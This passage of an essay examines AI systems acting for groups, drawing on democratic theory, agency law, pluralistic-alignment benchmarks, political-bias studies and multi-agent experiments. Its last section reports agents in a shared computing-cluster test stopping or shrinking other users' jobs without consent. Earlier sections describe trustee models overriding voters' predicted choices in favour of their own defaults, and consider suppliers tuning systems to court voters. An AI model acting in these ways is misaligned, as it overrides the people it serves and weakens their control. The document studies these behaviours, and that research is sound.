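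In *Rule Over None II* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny gives one account of that equality, arguing that democracy matters partly because nobody in it ranks below anybody else. Rule by a machine that no person controlled might be compatible with this idea, because obeying it might not place citizens below any other person. In practice, though, some people would write the machine's instructions and others would not, so some would again rank above others, and this would be harder to see.

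### Election, term and recall

Supporters of automated government can accept most of this and propose to put the system to a vote. Citizens would elect it for four years on the basis of its published instructions, and could recall it earlier if enough of them signed a petition. It would then have a better claim to authorisation than Diella, which voters did not choose separately. To remove Diella, Albanians would have to vote out Rama and his whole government.

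AI candidates have already stood for election, with a human who would have held the seat. If the system held the seat itself, voters would need to know exactly what they were electing. A politician's character usually changes slowly, but a supplier could replace an elected model overnight with one that voters had not approved. The vote would therefore have to cover a specific version of the model and its instructions, and any change other than a security fix would need new approval.

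Critics also doubt that a machine with nothing to lose can be accountable. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways elections can improve government. They can frighten politicians into behaving well, or they can help voters choose people who would behave well anyway. The threat of recall cannot frighten a program in any ordinary sense, but it can frighten the supplier, which would lose a contract. Recall can also help voters replace a bad system with a better one. However, a supplier that wanted to keep the contract might train the system to please voters just before elections, as some politicians do.

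Recall works only if a country can manage without the system, so a tax office has to keep staff who can assess returns. Someone other than the system also has to count the signatures on a recall petition.

With these safeguards, the proposal answers the objection that nobody could ever authorise an AI system. An elected and removable system could have a reasonable claim to run a licensing office. Its claim to authority is weaker for decisions that removing it cannot undo, such as starting a war. Voters can also remove a president too late, but they can put the president on trial, and the president has to live with the consequences alongside them.

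### Agents with several principals

Private groups rarely hold elections, and the law on acting for others is mostly about agreement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often rely on, defines agency by three main features: the principal and the agent both consent to the relationship, the agent acts under the principal's control, and the agent owes the principal loyalty.

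Control means that the principal can give the agent new instructions as the work proceeds. The principal can also withdraw the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking the promise may mean paying damages. There are narrow exceptions, such as when a lender holds the authority as security for a loan. Hobbes's subjects could never take their authority back, so they would not count as principals under this law.

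Loyalty requires agents to put the principal's interests first in matters within the relationship. They may not take secret commissions, help the other side or use the principal's confidential information for their own benefit. A principal can consent to some of these things, but only after the agent discloses the facts that would affect the decision. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that both could expect in the ordinary course of the work.

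The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so an AI agent does not count as an agent under this law. The Albanian court said something close to this about Diella. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

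The rules of agency are still a useful guide to designing a shared agent, because they reflect what people have needed from those who act for them. They also cover agents with several principals. Two people can appoint one agent jointly, as when business partners hire a broker, or one agent can act for people on opposite sides of a deal, such as a buyer and a seller. An agent acting for opposite sides must tell each that it also acts for the other, disclose whatever would reasonably affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. It can no longer push hard for either side, and both are entitled to know that before they agree to the arrangement.

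Lawyers follow stricter rules. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which most US states base their own rules, a lawyer with a conflict of interest may act for several clients only if the lawyer reasonably believes each will get competent and diligent help, the law allows the arrangement, and no client is making a claim against another in the same case. Each client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing, after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives.

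Under the official comments to the rules, a lawyer for joint clients should tell them at the outset that information relevant to the shared matter will not stay secret between them. The comments also state that if the clients' interests later become impossible to reconcile, the lawyer will ordinarily have to withdraw from representing all of them. The lawyer cannot then simply keep one client and act against another in the same matter, because duties to a former client continue.

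### When two users fall out

Suppose Omar and Rosa decide to rent extra computing time for a year at €500 a month, and ask the group's shared agent to find a supplier and sign for both of them. The supplier will be able to claim the full rent from either of them. The next morning, Omar tells the agent privately that he has accepted a job elsewhere and will leave after three months. He asks it not to tell Rosa.

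If the agent signs, Rosa could owe €4,500 for the remaining nine months. She was expecting Omar to pay half, so his silence could cost her €2,250 unless she recovers it from him later. An assistant that followed the privacy rule proposed by Yang and colleagues would keep Omar's secret, because Rosa has no permission to see his messages. But the rule would not stop the assistant from signing, which would betray Rosa.

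A careful lawyer would have warned them both on the first day that there could be no secrets about the rental, and Omar might then have kept his news to himself or told Rosa directly. Once he has told the lawyer, the lawyer should urge him to tell her. If he refuses, the lawyer should not sign, and should tell Rosa only that it is no longer possible to act for both of them. Rosa will probably guess that something is wrong, but she will do so before she owes any money. A shared agent could follow the same steps without great intelligence.

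Withdrawal is more complicated for software. Rosa might open a new conversation with the same model and ask how to negotiate with Omar. If the new conversation has no access to the old one, Omar's secret is safer than it would be with a lawyer, who would still remember it. But Rosa and Omar cannot tell whether the two conversations are separate, so whoever runs the system has to guarantee that they are.

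There may also be nobody to take over. Rosa can find another lawyer, but if the agent stops scheduling the cluster at midnight, nobody's jobs will run. The group needs a default for when this happens, such as equal shares of the cluster until everyone has met.

The four researchers compete for tokens every night, so an agent that withdrew at every conflict of interest would soon have to stop serving them. The *Restatement*'s rule on consent helps here. When the researchers agreed to a shared agent with a known rule for dividing the budget, they accepted that each of them would sometimes lose under that rule, but not that the agent could help one of them mislead another. The agent can therefore keep acting through ordinary conflicts over tokens, but should stop when loyalty to one user would mean deceiving someone else it serves.

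### The developer as an undeclared principal

Omar and Rosa know about each other, but the agent may also be acting for its developer, which can shape what the agent does without taking part in the conversation. In agency law, an undisclosed principal is one whose existence is unknown to the outsider dealing with the agent. With an AI system, the users may be the ones who are unaware of the developer's role and think they are the system's only principals.

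OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly open about this in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. Anthropic's constitution names Anthropic as one of Claude's principals, along with businesses and users. Readers can learn from these documents that the developer has authority over the model, but not whether the developer has an interest in a particular purchase.

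A developer can reasonably reply that setting rules does not make it a principal. Bar associations forbid lawyers to lie to courts, but this does not mean that the lawyers work for the bar association. The reply holds for rules that only limit what the agent may do for its users, such as a ban on helping to make weapons, but not for an instruction to recommend the developer's own services, which would have the agent pursue the developer's aims to the users' detriment. Many real instructions lie between these two cases. A rule to keep answers short, for example, may save the user time, the developer money, or both.

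The lawyers' rules cover a similar situation, in which someone other than the client pays, as when an insurer pays for a driver's defence. The lawyer may accept the money only if the client gives informed consent, the insurer does not interfere with the lawyer's professional judgment, and the client's information stays confidential. These conditions would suit both an institute that pays for the researchers' assistant and the developer that supplies it. The developer would have to disclose any instruction that a user would want to know about before relying on the agent. Auditors could check this by giving the agent the same task several times and changing only which supplier the developer owns.

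Several parties could fill this role for Diella. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the Albanian agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, but the decrees name only Rama. If an American supplier updated the underlying model and this changed how Diella scored bids, Rama would have to answer for a change that nobody in Albania had ordered or perhaps even noticed. There is no sign that this has happened, but his responsibility would mean more if the contract required the supplier to announce such changes and let the government refuse them.

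Control and liability usually go together in agency law. An employer who directs how employees work generally has to pay for the harm they do at work. Software contracts often separate the two by letting the developer keep control of the model while limiting what it owes if the model fails. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), which concerned a program that traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered, because the program did exactly what he had written. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, whose developer wrote no rule for the particular decision.

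Product liability does not close the gap either. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A firm that loses a contract, or a researcher whose job does not run, would have to rely on other law. List's condition that someone accept liability in advance therefore has a practical purpose.

### Which powers would be enough

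An AI system can have a principal who formally has full responsibility for it, even though the people it affects cannot stop or correct it. Whether this arrangement is good enough depends on what the system decides and how much of the damage people could undo. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Removal | Explanation | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, or a draft that someone signs | The user can ignore it | Main reasons and sources | The person who signs |
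| Dividing a shared budget under agreed rules | A majority of members can replace it, and a manual method is ready | The rule it applied, in enough detail for a loser to check | Whoever runs the system |
| Contracts with outsiders | Each principal can withdraw authority for future contracts | A record of all instructions, including the developer's | A named person or organisation with assets |
| Ranking bids or benefit claims for a state | An official can overrule any result, and parliament can end the system's use | Reasons that a court can review | The state, which can recover money from the supplier |
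| War, criminal punishment or changes to election law | Removal afterwards is not enough | Public debate before the decision | Officials who can lose office or face trial |

The last row suggests how to identify which decisions a society itself must authorise. Accountability after the event works when people can reverse a decision or compensate those it harmed. It fails when the harm is irreversible, as in war, or when the decision weakens people's power to hold anyone to account, as a change to election law might. In those cases, people have to authorise the decision beforehand. This test doesn't settle every case, because an appeal can restore a refused benefit but may come too late for someone who lost their home while waiting.

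The powers in the table also have to work in practice, and groups can test that. The researchers could switch their agent off for a week and see whether they can still run the cluster. An auditor could give officials some deliberately bad rankings and count how many they overrule. If the officials approved nearly all the bad rankings, their signatures would offer little protection.

Albania could run that audit before Diella evaluates its first real tender. A harder test will come afterwards, when losing firms challenge the results in court. The judge will need to know why one bid scored higher than another, and whether the official who signed had the time and information to decide differently. If the government cannot show this, the tool will have replaced a public power, which the Constitutional Court has said a tool may not do.

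## Does one model carry the range of views it speaks for

Albania's prime minister answers for Diella, but that would not make its rankings reflect what Albanians want. Researchers can test separately whether a model reflects the people it speaks for, and their results depend heavily on what they expect the model to match.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Under Overton pluralism, the model's answer to a question includes every reasonable view. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective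 on request, such as that of a religion or a political school. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 per cent of a city's residents would say yes, the model should answer yes about 30 per cent of the time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares the three kinds of pluralism on the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Overton pluralism would suit an adviser to the council, who should set out all the main positions. A personal agent for a resident who has trouble walking needs steerable pluralism, because it has to argue from that resident's priorities. A model that stands in for an opinion poll needs to match the percentage of people who hold each view.

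A model can succeed at one of these and fail badly at another. Suppose half the residents live in the centre and half in the suburbs, and the model has their opinions the wrong way round:

| | Centre | Suburbs | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in favour | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers in favour | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model matches the city as a whole perfectly, so a citywide poll would reveal no fault. But anyone who used it to represent the suburbs would get an answer off by 60 points. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers for two unnamed groups to show that this is mathematically possible, not to report a finding.

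Each kind of pluralism also depends on somebody's choices. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A model that adopts a group's perspective may produce a stereotype of it, so someone has to decide how broadly to define the group. A chatbot with users in every country has no obvious population to match, so someone has to choose one.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and safe, can make it a worse substitute for a poll but possibly a better adviser. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that this training reduces distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* concluded that much of the lost variety was irrelevant or unhelpful text. The trained models also gave longer answers, which combined points that the untrained model would have spread over several.

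### How many views one answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, which measures how many views an answer covers by asking the people who hold them. The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, on subjects from gun control to whether children should look after their elderly parents. They wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements.

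As in Collective Constitutional AI, software grouped the participants by how they had voted. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5 ("mostly represented"). Its score was the share of views it covered, averaged over the questions. The models averaged 0.39, so a typical answer covered about two views in five. Even combining the best answers from all eight models would leave out 31 per cent of the views.

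The question about gun control produced six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. About 66 per cent of participants held one of those two views, so o4-mini scored 0.66 when each view was weighted by its popularity. The other seven models covered none of the six. The unweighted score counts every view equally, while the weighted score comes closer to counting every person equally. A model that scored low on the first and high on the second would be serving the majority at the expense of everyone else.

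Overall, larger groups felt better represented, but the correlation was weak (0.25). On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that covered only the most popular view on each question, so the models often failed to represent majorities well, too.

The threshold is demanding, since a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as unrepresented. The eight models are also old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer ones on the political questions, using another model to predict how people would rate them. Grok-4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models.

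A low score may reflect how a model usually answers more than what it can do. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also scored higher with the liberal side, while Grok 4.1 was almost even at 0.61 and 0.60. Asking GPT 5.4 for a short paragraph from each side removed nearly all of its gap, with averages of 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among conservatives.

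People gave only slightly higher approval, about 0.75, to answers that took their own side. Balance reduced approval more on some issues, including by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion. A participant who disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin". But winning approval from two sides is easier than covering every view. Two paragraphs on gun control might satisfy most supporters and opponents and still leave out several of the six positions in OvertonBench.

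### How narrow the models' values are

If every leading model had the same values, people who didn't share them would have no leading model to switch to. The evidence suggests that models share a common tendency but also have real differences. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) tested 28 models from eight companies with writing tasks that drew out their political positions indirectly. Many of the models were economically left-wing and socially liberal by default. They differed more in which other positions they would express. Google's Gemini models would express the widest range and DeepSeek's the narrowest.

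*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared leading models with a panel of physicians on clinical decisions. The models differed substantially from one another, and most of their priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. This is reassuring about the market as a whole, but a patient deals only with the model the hospital has bought. Every copy of that model has the same priorities, so running fifty copies doesn't give the hospital the range of views that fifty doctors would.

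A single model could in theory provide the missing variety by playing many people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested this by giving each model 1,144 personas and comparing their answers on personality and moral reasoning with those of 2,058 real people. Most of the simulated populations formed a few clusters near the human average, with nobody at the extremes. The populations covered between 6% and 80% of the human range, depending on the model. Even the model that reached 80% had only about half the human score for the number of independent ways individuals differed. Adding more personas barely helped, so a simulated parliament of 500 members may contain far fewer than 500 points of view.

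Asking a model to play a typical citizen of a country has a related problem, because an average can hide differences between groups. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, into five types. About 24 per cent were "quiet conformists", who scored low on every value, and about 10 per cent were "dynamic challengers", who cared most about stimulation, power and independence. Countries differed mainly in their mix of the five types. Averaging a country's quiet conformists and dynamic challengers would produce a moderately adventurous person who resembles neither group.

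### What happens to small groups

The best recent evidence on groups within a country comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). It tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, on 382 cases where a group's survey answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling error. The models scored 79 to 83 per cent on predicting the direction of the difference, with an answer equal to the national figure counted as half right. They gave exactly the national figure in 14 to 20 per cent of cases and got the direction right in 87 to 88 per cent of the rest.

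These models therefore rarely reverse groups, as the imaginary model did with the city and its suburbs. More often they fail to show that a group is different. This mistake is worse for minorities, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose 90 per cent of a country belongs to a group in which 70 per cent support a policy, and 10 per cent belongs to a group in which 20 per cent do. The national figure is 65 per cent. A model that gives this figure for both groups is 5 points out for the majority and 45 points out for the minority.

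A model can also get the direction right without representing a group accurately. In the same example, a model that put the minority at 64 per cent would get full marks for direction but misrepresent most of the minority's members.

### Delegates and trustees in an experiment

A delegate can be judged by how accurately it represents people's views, whereas a trustee may depart from those views on purpose. *From Delegates to Trustees* compared the two roles in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and had the models vote on their behalf on 15 policies. Ten of the policies, such as a higher minimum wage, were contested. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination and limits on carbon emissions.

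As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how much the person would benefit from a yes and from a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. The researchers then combined the estimates, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

value of a vote = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Suppose the model scores a yes vote at 40 in the short term and 75 in the long term, and a no vote at 70 and 50. With α at 0.8, yes scores 47 overall and no scores 66, so the trustee votes no. With α at 0.2, yes scores 68 and no scores 54, so it votes yes. The person's opinion does not enter this calculation directly. The model supplies the four estimates, and whoever sets α decides how much the future counts. A second version of the experiment replaced the two periods with six of five years each and gave later ones less weight.

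On the settled issues, trustees that emphasised the long term were usually closer to the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions was 75 per cent among delegates and nearly 100 per cent among these trustees. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording of the question.

On the contested issues, the trustees moved towards whatever the model favoured when it voted for nobody in particular. Agreement with this default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent on average. The movement was very uneven across voters:

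| Imaginary voters | Delegate's agreement with the model's default | Trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The shifts away from voters' own predicted votes were largest for Republicans and people on low incomes. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had judged their interests well, and the shifts are therefore not errors in the ordinary sense. But a trustee that nearly always ends up at its own prior opinion has probably made little use of the voter's biography.

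The improvement on settled issues is also hard to interpret, because the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all five. A trustee that followed its own opinion would have produced the same result. To test whether this happened, researchers would need issues on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong. On contested issues, the larger models shifted more than the smaller ones, so better models will not necessarily reduce the problem there.

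### Positions that drift

Even an agent that starts from the right position may not keep it. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues set up debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and one with no stated politics, on subjects including abortion, gun violence and climate change. They ran each ten-round debate ten times.

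The Republican agents moved towards the Democratic position, while the other two mostly stayed where they were. Much of the movement came at the end. When the instructions announced a closing statement, the Republican agents moved from their mid-debate position by an average of 2.2 times the distance they had already covered. Without the announcement, they hardly moved. Movement in one direction across several models suggests that training caused it, rather than the arguments, though a human Republican might also change their mind in a debate. The models were small and are now old, and another small model scored the statements, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

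*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) examines whose arguments a model accepts, using nearly 150,000 five-turn conversations with four Qwen and Llama models. In some, simulated users with different politics defended the same position. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user because it would give the state more power.

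With the position held fixed, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument than the right-wing user's. The gap between left-wing and radical right-wing users was 27.5 points. Some of this could reflect better arguments from the left-wing users, although human reviewers had checked the arguments for comparable quality. This matters for any shared agent that hears from everyone before deciding, because giving people equal time to speak does not guarantee that the agent will weigh their arguments equally.

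The preference was easy to change. When Elbouanani and colleagues retrained the smallest model on political articles from Wikipedia, it favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points. When they trained it on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's models, it favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. Developers can therefore correct such a bias or choose whom it favours, and users would have trouble noticing either change.

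### One Gemini and two answers

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The head of a new agency for investigating serious crimes had just attended a cabinet meeting, and the opposition had objected that this threatened the agency's independence, since it might have to investigate the government. The answer Lee posted rejected the objection on the grounds that the law places the agency under the president's authority (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

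Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared an answer that presidential supervision could threaten the agency's neutrality, and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini only to check facts about the law.

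Some of these answers are compatible. The law can place an agency under the president even if having the agency's chief in the cabinet damages public confidence. A good lawyer would have told both sides both things, but each side asked only for the point it wanted and published that. To that extent, the failure came from how the two sides used the model.

Lim (2026), in *Stop saying these things about AI*, attributes the problem partly to how developers tune models. They tune them to satisfy the person typing, so the models tend to agree unless someone pushes them to object. If Gemini would give Lee and Yoon different answers to the same question because of who was asking, careful wording would not have solved the problem. We can't tell from their posts whether it would, because they asked different questions. Researchers could test this by asking the same question and changing only what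 the user reveals about their politics.

Neither explanation makes this a failure of unity. Gemini is a model that runs in a vast number of separate conversations, and nothing requires it to reach the same conclusion in each. Steerable pluralism even requires different answers for different perspectives. Unity in Hobbes's sense would have required Koreans to authorise Gemini to interpret their constitution, which they had not done.

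When an AI system only gives advice, getting several different answers can help. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommends checking a chatbot's sources and, for hard questions, trying several independent models, preferably from different countries. But a shared agent that makes decisions needs to give one answer, because it can't promise the same tokens to both Omar and Rosa. Its users would have to agree on the wording of the question, ask it once and let everyone see the full exchange. If Lee and his opponents had done this, they would at least have been arguing about the same answer.

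### Accuracy and the right to act

A model that passed all of these tests would still have no right to decide for a city's residents, just as a perfect exit poll gives the pollster no right to appoint the government. The model would also correctly predict whether the residents wanted it to act for them. If they did, the council could easily confirm it by asking, so the model's accuracy would be no reason not to ask them.

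An inaccurate model that people had authorised would have a stronger claim to act for them, like an elected politician who misreads the voters. If the four researchers know that their assistant misjudges somebody's priorities about one night in ten, and they authorise it anyway, its honest mistakes bind them. Their consent would count for much less if the developer had told them that the assistant was almost never wrong.

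Authorisation also protects people poorly when the mistakes fall mainly on a minority. Suppose the assistant misjudges Viktor's priorities three nights in ten and everyone else's one night in fifty. The other three are satisfied, so Viktor would lose a vote to replace it. He needs a right to correct the assistant's account of his priorities without the majority's consent. He also needs error rates for each person to show that he has a case, because an average would hide how much higher his is.

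People who judge a representative by how closely it resembles the people it represents should therefore look at the groups it represents worst. They would have good reason to trust a model more if it became as accurate about small groups as it is about large ones, and if members of the small groups agreed that it portrayed them fairly. If only its average accuracy improved, they should trust it no more than before.

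Those who insist on authorisation should instead look at whether people still authorise a model after learning how often it is wrong about people like them. *From Delegates to Trustees* proposes such a study, in which real people learn about the trade-offs and then say whether they endorse a trustee's reasoning. Researchers could show Republican voters how far the trustees moved the votes of imaginary Republicans, then let them choose between a delegate, a trustee and no AI representative. If most chose the trustee, the charge that it overrides them would be much weaker. If most refused it, Democrats' approval would not give it the right to vote for Republicans.

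## One shared agent or one agent for each person

Letting voters choose between a delegate and a trustee assumes that each voter has their own AI agent. Several writers on AI and democracy think everyone should have one, because a personal agent never has to put one person's wishes ahead of another's, which a system that represents a divided group must sometimes do.

### An agent for every citizen

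The best-known proposal for giving each person their own agent is augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo put forward in the late 2010s. Each citizen would have a "digital twin", a software agent that learns their views and takes part in politics on their behalf. In a later paper, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo reject a single AI politician that listens to everybody and say they want "an ensemble of AI agents, each controlled by its own human" (quoted in Lavi, *One Person, One Bot*, 2025).

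Lavi would replace "one person, one vote" with "one person, one bot". Direct democracy doesn't work in a large country because hardly anyone has time to read every bill. An agent could read them all and vote on each according to its owner's preferences. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who brings expertise the client lacks.

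Lavi worries about manipulation because the agents would get their information mainly from digital media, and a campaign of false stories could shift many votes quickly. Lavi would therefore keep a constitution that ordinary votes could not easily change, and might let citizens choose their agents' sources. On privacy, Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect secrets on computers, and that people care less about political anonymity than they used to. Lavi overlooks that the secret ballot also stops voters from proving how they voted, so that nobody can reliably buy or force a vote. An employer who made employees show him their agents would know how each of them was going to vote on every bill.

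Lavi takes most seriously the worry that somebody powerful would have to set up the system and then give up power to it. Lavi replies only that a model has to be developed before anyone will adopt it.

Personal agents also don't solve the discursive dilemma, since the majorities among a million perfectly faithful agents could still contradict one another.

### Agents that answer only to their users

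Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for personal agents because of the commercial interests of platform companies. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal, from a go-between, who deals with several. Amazon and Google are go-betweens that set the terms on which other people interact and profit from those interactions. If such companies also control our AI agents, Kapoor and colleagues expect the agents to have as much information about each user as a close friend does, and to use it for the company's benefit.

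Their alternative is the agent advocate, which the user controls and which has no duties to a platform. It could run on the user's computer or in a private cloud. It could gather posts from several social networks without the advertising, or make it easier to switch to a competing service.

By this definition, a shared agent is always a go-between, but the complaint is much weaker if whoever runs the agent makes no money from it.

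Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates would not solve collective action problems between agents. They also want the agents' transactions to pass through independent clearinghouses, which would monitor for fraud and collusion and give people a remedy when something goes wrong. Their proposal therefore combines personal agents with shared institutions. They argue that the clearinghouses would not become new platforms, because each would have one limited job.

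### Richer people, stronger agents

Companies and governments will also have agents, and can pay for better ones. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks us to imagine suing a large corporation. It can already hire better lawyers than we can, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent sometimes outsmarts them. Kulveit expects a cheap AI model to lose to an expensive one with plenty of computing time.

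Even if every agent were equally capable, a company's agents could share information and follow one strategy, while its customers' agents would each pursue different goals. Kulveit thinks personal agents would help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He calls this the Leviathan.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability. That might work for someone buying a sofa, who can go to another shop, but it won't help a tenant in a dispute with her landlord, because she can't choose a landlord with a weaker agent.

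There is a little evidence on how much the model matters. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget negotiations, which used models from five companies, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. A second set of 6,000 negotiations used only Google's Gemini models. In these, the group's budget was 1.28 percentage points closer to a person's own when the strongest model represented them than when the weakest did. The advantage is small, but the discussions were polite and a separate model wrote the result. Kulveit worries about hard bargaining, where the gap could be much larger.

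### Many authorities instead of one

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also reject a single AI that represents everybody, but they would put communities rather than individuals in charge. They prefer many systems under different authorities, whereas most work on pluralistic alignment tries to make one system reflect many views. A company would train a base model with fundamental safety and legal limits, and communities and app developers would adapt copies of it. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country would then differ from one for a secular country, and neither would have to use a corporate tone.

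One person's preferences can't determine how an agent should behave around other people. Someone may teach their assistant to swear in private, but the group's norms apply once it talks to anyone else.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They think much work on alignment makes this assumption, including Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise let people live with disagreements that never end. They want authority over AI to be spread in the same way among users, developers, platforms and regulators. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites this work in support of oversight by many legitimate centres, and expects most of the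 experiments to use models with public weights.

The 2024 paper describes difficulties with its own approach. An extremist network could adapt its copy of the model to deny the Holocaust. Members of a community may leave it to others to correct their model. People who dislike their community's model could move to another community, but they may not want to leave their friends.

This is a good argument against one AI for the whole world, but not against a shared agent for four colleagues who belong to the same community and have one budget to divide.

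### Group results with separate agents

Paliskara and colleagues measured what happens to a group's results when each member has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In 25, researchers share a computing cluster, and in 3, programmers try to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. In 24, the setting is a clinic with a full calendar, and in 25, personal assistants arrange a group's meals, bookings or trips. The experiments used up to five models in each setting: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba.

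A coordinator, one agent serving everybody, was compared with teams in which each agent served one user. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. Something was scarce in every scenario, but most scenarios allowed a sensible compromise. In one, four researchers share a cluster. Nadia needs her results for an executive review on Monday, and Viktor wants his for a paper. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as necessary. Rosa says that Friday would be fine. Anyone who heard all four would have a fair idea of what to do, but each personal agent starts with only its own user's request.

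The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for the two Anthropic models, with teams that could exchange messages:

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Value of fixes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
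| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. On the cluster, teams that could not exchange messages scored only 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

### Why the teams failed

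Many agents on the cluster did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Jobs started automatically, and the less important ones used up tokens that the others needed unless someone stopped them. Token use on jobs that never finished was the factor most closely associated with large teams' low scores.

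Some agents took charge by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5's agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5's never. Another model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the total amount of finished work can go up when one agent wrongs another agent's user.

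Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. The lead improved the results of teams of every size, and when they also instructed it to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the coordinator, because they instructed the lead to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but ended the coordinator's request with "Do your best for everyone."

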